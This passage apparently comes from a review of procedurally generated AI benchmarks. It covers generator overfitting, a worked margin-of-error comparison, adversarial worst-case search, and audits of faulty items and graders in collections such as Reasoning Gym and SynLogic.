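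A lower score on a second generator's items may mean overfitting to the first generator, but the new items may also be harder, or the second generator's author may have understood the task differently. Three projects have written generators for the original ARC-AGI puzzles. In one puzzle, the handmade examples always show three pink rectangles on a 15 × 15 grid. The RE-ARC generator varies the number of rectangles, their colours and the size of the grid, while ARC-GEN keeps all three as in the originals. The third project, BARC, includes solution programs for 108 puzzles, which pass on ARC-GEN's examples for all 108 but on RE-ARC's for only 4. These programs are too narrow if the task is the general idea behind the handmade examples, but it would be odd to call them overfitted if the task is only what those examples show.

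Human-made and real cases don't depend on any generator, so they can reveal gaps that all the generators share. But they are usually few, published ones may have leaked into training data, and real cases often have no agreed answer. Differences in difficulty also matter, as they did with human-designed game levels.

Deveci and colleagues tested their trained model on thirteen outside benchmarks, some human-made and some generated. Its scores changed by between −0.8 and +5.4 points, far less than the 32.9 points it gained on ArgGYM. Many of these benchmarks are poor tests of transfer. Some cover mathematics or programming, and on the two closest to ArgGYM in form, the model already scored 93% and 94% before training, which left little room to improve. The 5.4-point gain was on difficult science questions and came partly from the trained model running out of space less often. On questions that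 both versions finished, the gain was 1.9 points, which could be chance.

Belief-R is more informative. It tests whether a model revises a conclusion when new evidence arrives, which is close to ArgGYM's purpose, and the model had plenty of room to improve. Its score went from 49.9 to 49.6. The model therefore seems to have gained only a narrow ability from ArgGYM. The experiment cannot show whether it learned shortcuts or real skill with formal arguments, because Deveci and colleagues had a second engine to check the answers but no second generator to supply the problems.

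### A worked comparison

Suppose a developer has tuned a model on one of two generators. A tester runs it on three sets of 1,000 items and compares it with a reference model tuned on neither.

| Model | First generator, old seeds | First generator, new seeds | Second generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned | 92% | 91% | 74% |
| Reference | 70% | – | 66% |

1. A score p on n independent items has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 0.86 points for the old seeds and 0.90 for the new ones. The standard error of the difference is √(0.86² + 0.90²) = 1.25 points, and multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of 2.4 points. The 1-point gap between seeds is within noise.
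2. From the old seeds to the second generator, the tuned model loses 92 − 74 = 18 points, with a margin of 3.2. Noise cannot explain this, but greater difficulty might.
3. The reference model loses 70 − 66 = 4 points. Since it was tuned on neither generator, this is an estimate of how much harder the second one is. That leaves 18 − 4 = 14 points.
4. All four scores contribute noise to this result. Their standard errors are 0.86, 1.39, 1.45 and 1.50 points, which combine to 2.65, so the margin is about 5 points.

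The tuned model has therefore lost about 14 points, plus or minus 5, that neither chance nor this estimate of difficulty explains. Starting from the new seeds instead gives 17 and 13 points, and is slightly better because it leaves out any memorized items.

If the reference is the same model before tuning, then tuning added 22 points on the first generator and 8 on the second, so about a third of the improvement carried over. The 8-point gain has a margin of error of 4 points, so the tuned model probably gained some skill.

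The subtraction in step 3 assumes that extra difficulty lowers both models' scores by the same number of points. Extra difficulty may instead raise their error rates in the same proportion. The reference model's errors rose from 30% to 34%, or by about an eighth. The same proportional increase would take the tuned model's errors from 8% to 9%, so it should have scored 91% on the second generator, and the unexplained loss is 17 points. The size of the loss depends somewhat on which assumption is used, but it is far from zero under both.

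The choice of reference model can distort the result more. If its developer secretly trained it on the first generator, its own score will drop too much on the second, and the tester will underestimate the overfitting. A tuned model may also lose points on the second generator only because it still uses the first one's answer format, so the tester should read a sample of the wrong answers.

### Searching for the worst case

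All of these checks compare averages, which can hide rare failures. Nugent and Deng look for such failures with a method they call procedural adversarial learning. Their generators turn 13 to 69 numbers, each between 0 and 1, into an image with a correct label. The numbers control features such as lighting, furniture and body pose. A search program then looks for the numbers that make a trained network fail:

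1. It draws 512 settings from a bell-shaped distribution, renders the images and measures the network's error on each.
2. It moves the distribution toward the settings with the largest errors and adjusts its spread.
3. It repeats this for a million images. A different search method, which explores the whole range more evenly, gets another million.

The researchers also tested the worst images found for each network on all the other networks. They used a similar search in training. Each batch of 256 images contained 32 random ones and 224 from searches that adapted to the network as it learned. The table compares this with ordinary training on random images for two of their four tasks, estimating the angle of a surface at each point and locating a person's joints.

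| Task | Training | Median error | Worst of 65,536 random images | Worst found by search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface angle | Random images | 0.9° | 5.5° | 43.4° |
| Surface angle | With search | 1.7° | 3.5° | 16.0° |
| Body pose | Random images | 16 mm | 114 mm | 569 mm |
| Body pose | With search | 27 mm | 97 mm | 320 mm |

The search found an error about eight times as large as the worst in the random test of surface angles. If 65,536 random images include no failure of that size, such failures probably make up fewer than one in 20,000 of the generator's images. They hardly affect the average, but they matter if they are more common in the target distribution or if a single mistake has serious consequences. Training with the search cut the worst error to about a third across the four tasks, but it increased the typical error in the two tasks shown.

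The worst case found is only a lower limit on the true one. On the task with 69 parameters, pooling the images found for different networks raised the worst error of the search-trained networks 2.65-fold, so the searches aimed at each network had missed images with much larger errors. The researchers also tested SAM 3, a large image model that had not trained on their images. On a chair-finding task, a million-image search found a worst error of 2.98, less than the 3.29 found in the random test.

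Even a perfect search would cover only what the generator can produce. Because the pose generator leaves out upside-down people, a network could fail on every handstand and still have an excellent worst-case score. Training with the search may also fit a network more closely to the generator, and the researchers tested networks trained this way only on images from the same generators.

The search is also why every image must be solvable. Otherwise, the search would tend to find images with no right answer and report them as the network's worst failures.

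### Faulty items

Errors in a generator are a problem for ordinary tests too, because they can reward the wrong thing. Sileo and colleagues audited two other public collections as well as their own. They confirmed serious faults in 13 of the 105 tasks in Reasoning Gym, the library used in several of the training experiments above, and in nine generators from a collection called SynLogic. Three of the faults show how differently such errors can affect a model:

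- One Reasoning Gym task asks whether a pattern of cells will eventually stop changing. The grader gives full marks to any answer that isn't blank.
- Another Reasoning Gym task labels some invalid arguments valid. They have the form "all cats are animals, all dogs are animals, so all cats are dogs".
- SynLogic's version of Futoshiki, a number puzzle with "greater than" and "less than" signs between cells, chooses the signs at random without looking at the stored solution. With four signs, the solution satisfies the puzzle only one time in 16.

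A model trained by comparing its attempts with one another would score perfectly on the first task but learn nothing from it, since every attempt earns the same reward. It would learn a fallacy from the second. New seeds don't help, because the program repeats the error on each of them. Testing with a second generator should show a discrepancy, but the tester may then mistake a fault in the first generator for a fault in the model.

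To find such errors, Sileo and colleagues had language models review the code, the questions, the stored answers and the graders. They also had a small model answer easy items, and followed up wherever it didn't get full marks. This second check can't catch a grader that accepts every answer, so they also recommend testing each grader on answers known to be wrong. They counted faults only after people had confirmed them.

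The audit can't be used to rank the collections, as Sileo and colleagues acknowledge, because they had repeatedly corrected their own generators during development and examined the others only afterwards. Some faults affect only certain items, so the 13 faulty tasks don't mean that 12% of Reasoning Gym's items are wrong.

Impossible items caused a public dispute over Apple's study. In its river-crossing puzzle, several actors and their agents have to cross a river by boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present. The boat holds three people when there are four or more pairs. Lawsen pointed out that this version has no solution for six or more pairs, so a model that correctly called those puzzles impossible would still score zero. A model trained on such a test would learn never to call a puzzle impossible.

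Some of the failures were on solvable puzzles. Shojaee and colleagues report that models also failed with three pairs, a puzzle that takes 11 moves, and sometimes went wrong by the fourth move. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated the test with Gemini 2.5 Pro, using only solvable puzzles. It did worst with four and five pairs and a boat that held three, but reliably solved the puzzle for 100 pairs when the boat held four.

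The result for 100 pairs is less impressive than it sounds, because a boat with four seats allows a simple repeating solution. Two pairs cross and one pair brings the boat back, which gets everyone across in 197 trips without separating an actor from their agent. The number of pairs is a poor measure of difficulty, and both the original collapse and the later success depended heavily on the size of the boat. A simple program could have caught the impossible puzzles in advance. Six pairs and a boat have only 2¹³ = 8,192 possible arrangements, which a computer can search almost instantly.

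### Making a generator harder to fit

Clarke and colleagues suggest keeping a generator and all its output private so that developers cannot train on it. Developers could still use any scores they receive to decide which changes to keep, but they would learn much less about the patterns in the generator's output than they would from thousands of examples.

Keeping a test's code secret also makes it harder for outsiders to find faults. Clarke and colleagues read CLadder's code and discovered why its collider questions have fixed answers, and the audit of Reasoning Gym also relied on public code. A tester could reduce this problem by letting an independent auditor read the code, or by publishing it once the test is retired.

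Another approach is to make the generator match human-made tasks so closely that any pattern worth learning is also present in the originals. ARC-GEN is an attempt to do this for the first ARC-AGI. Each puzzle has its own function, with parameters such as the position, size and colour of each rectangle. With the right parameters, these functions reproduce every original example exactly. This guards against a generator that is too narrow, such as one that draws only solid rectangles when some of the originals have holes.

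ARC-GEN's ability to reproduce the original examples doesn't show that it generates features at the right frequencies. Most puzzles have only three to five examples, so its author had to judge, for instance, how often a rectangle should have a hole. The generator also inherits the limits of the originals, and its author notes that the second version of ARC-AGI, which emphasizes other abilities, will need new generators. Close matching suits ARC-GEN's purpose, which was to check entries in a contest for the shortest program that solves each puzzle. Contestants might have stored the few published answers, but storing answers to hundreds of generated examples per puzzle would make a program too long to win.

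An author can also keep revising the generator to remove known shortcuts or add variety, for example by joining tasks into chains, but scores from different versions are then hard to compare. Nugent and Deng redesigned their chair generator partly because colours in the prototype changed abruptly with other settings, which hid failures from the search. For networks trained by the same method, the worst error found by separate searches rose from 0.17 to 0.64 between versions, while the worst error from pooled searches fell from 1.66 to 0.72. These changes don't show whether the networks got better or worse.

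Running the same reference models on both versions links their scores, using the same arithmetic as in the worked comparison. With 1,000 items per set, the margin is again about 5 points. Reducing it to 1 point takes about 27,000 items per set, which a program can easily generate. But the comparison still assumes that the revision changed the difficulty equally for every model.
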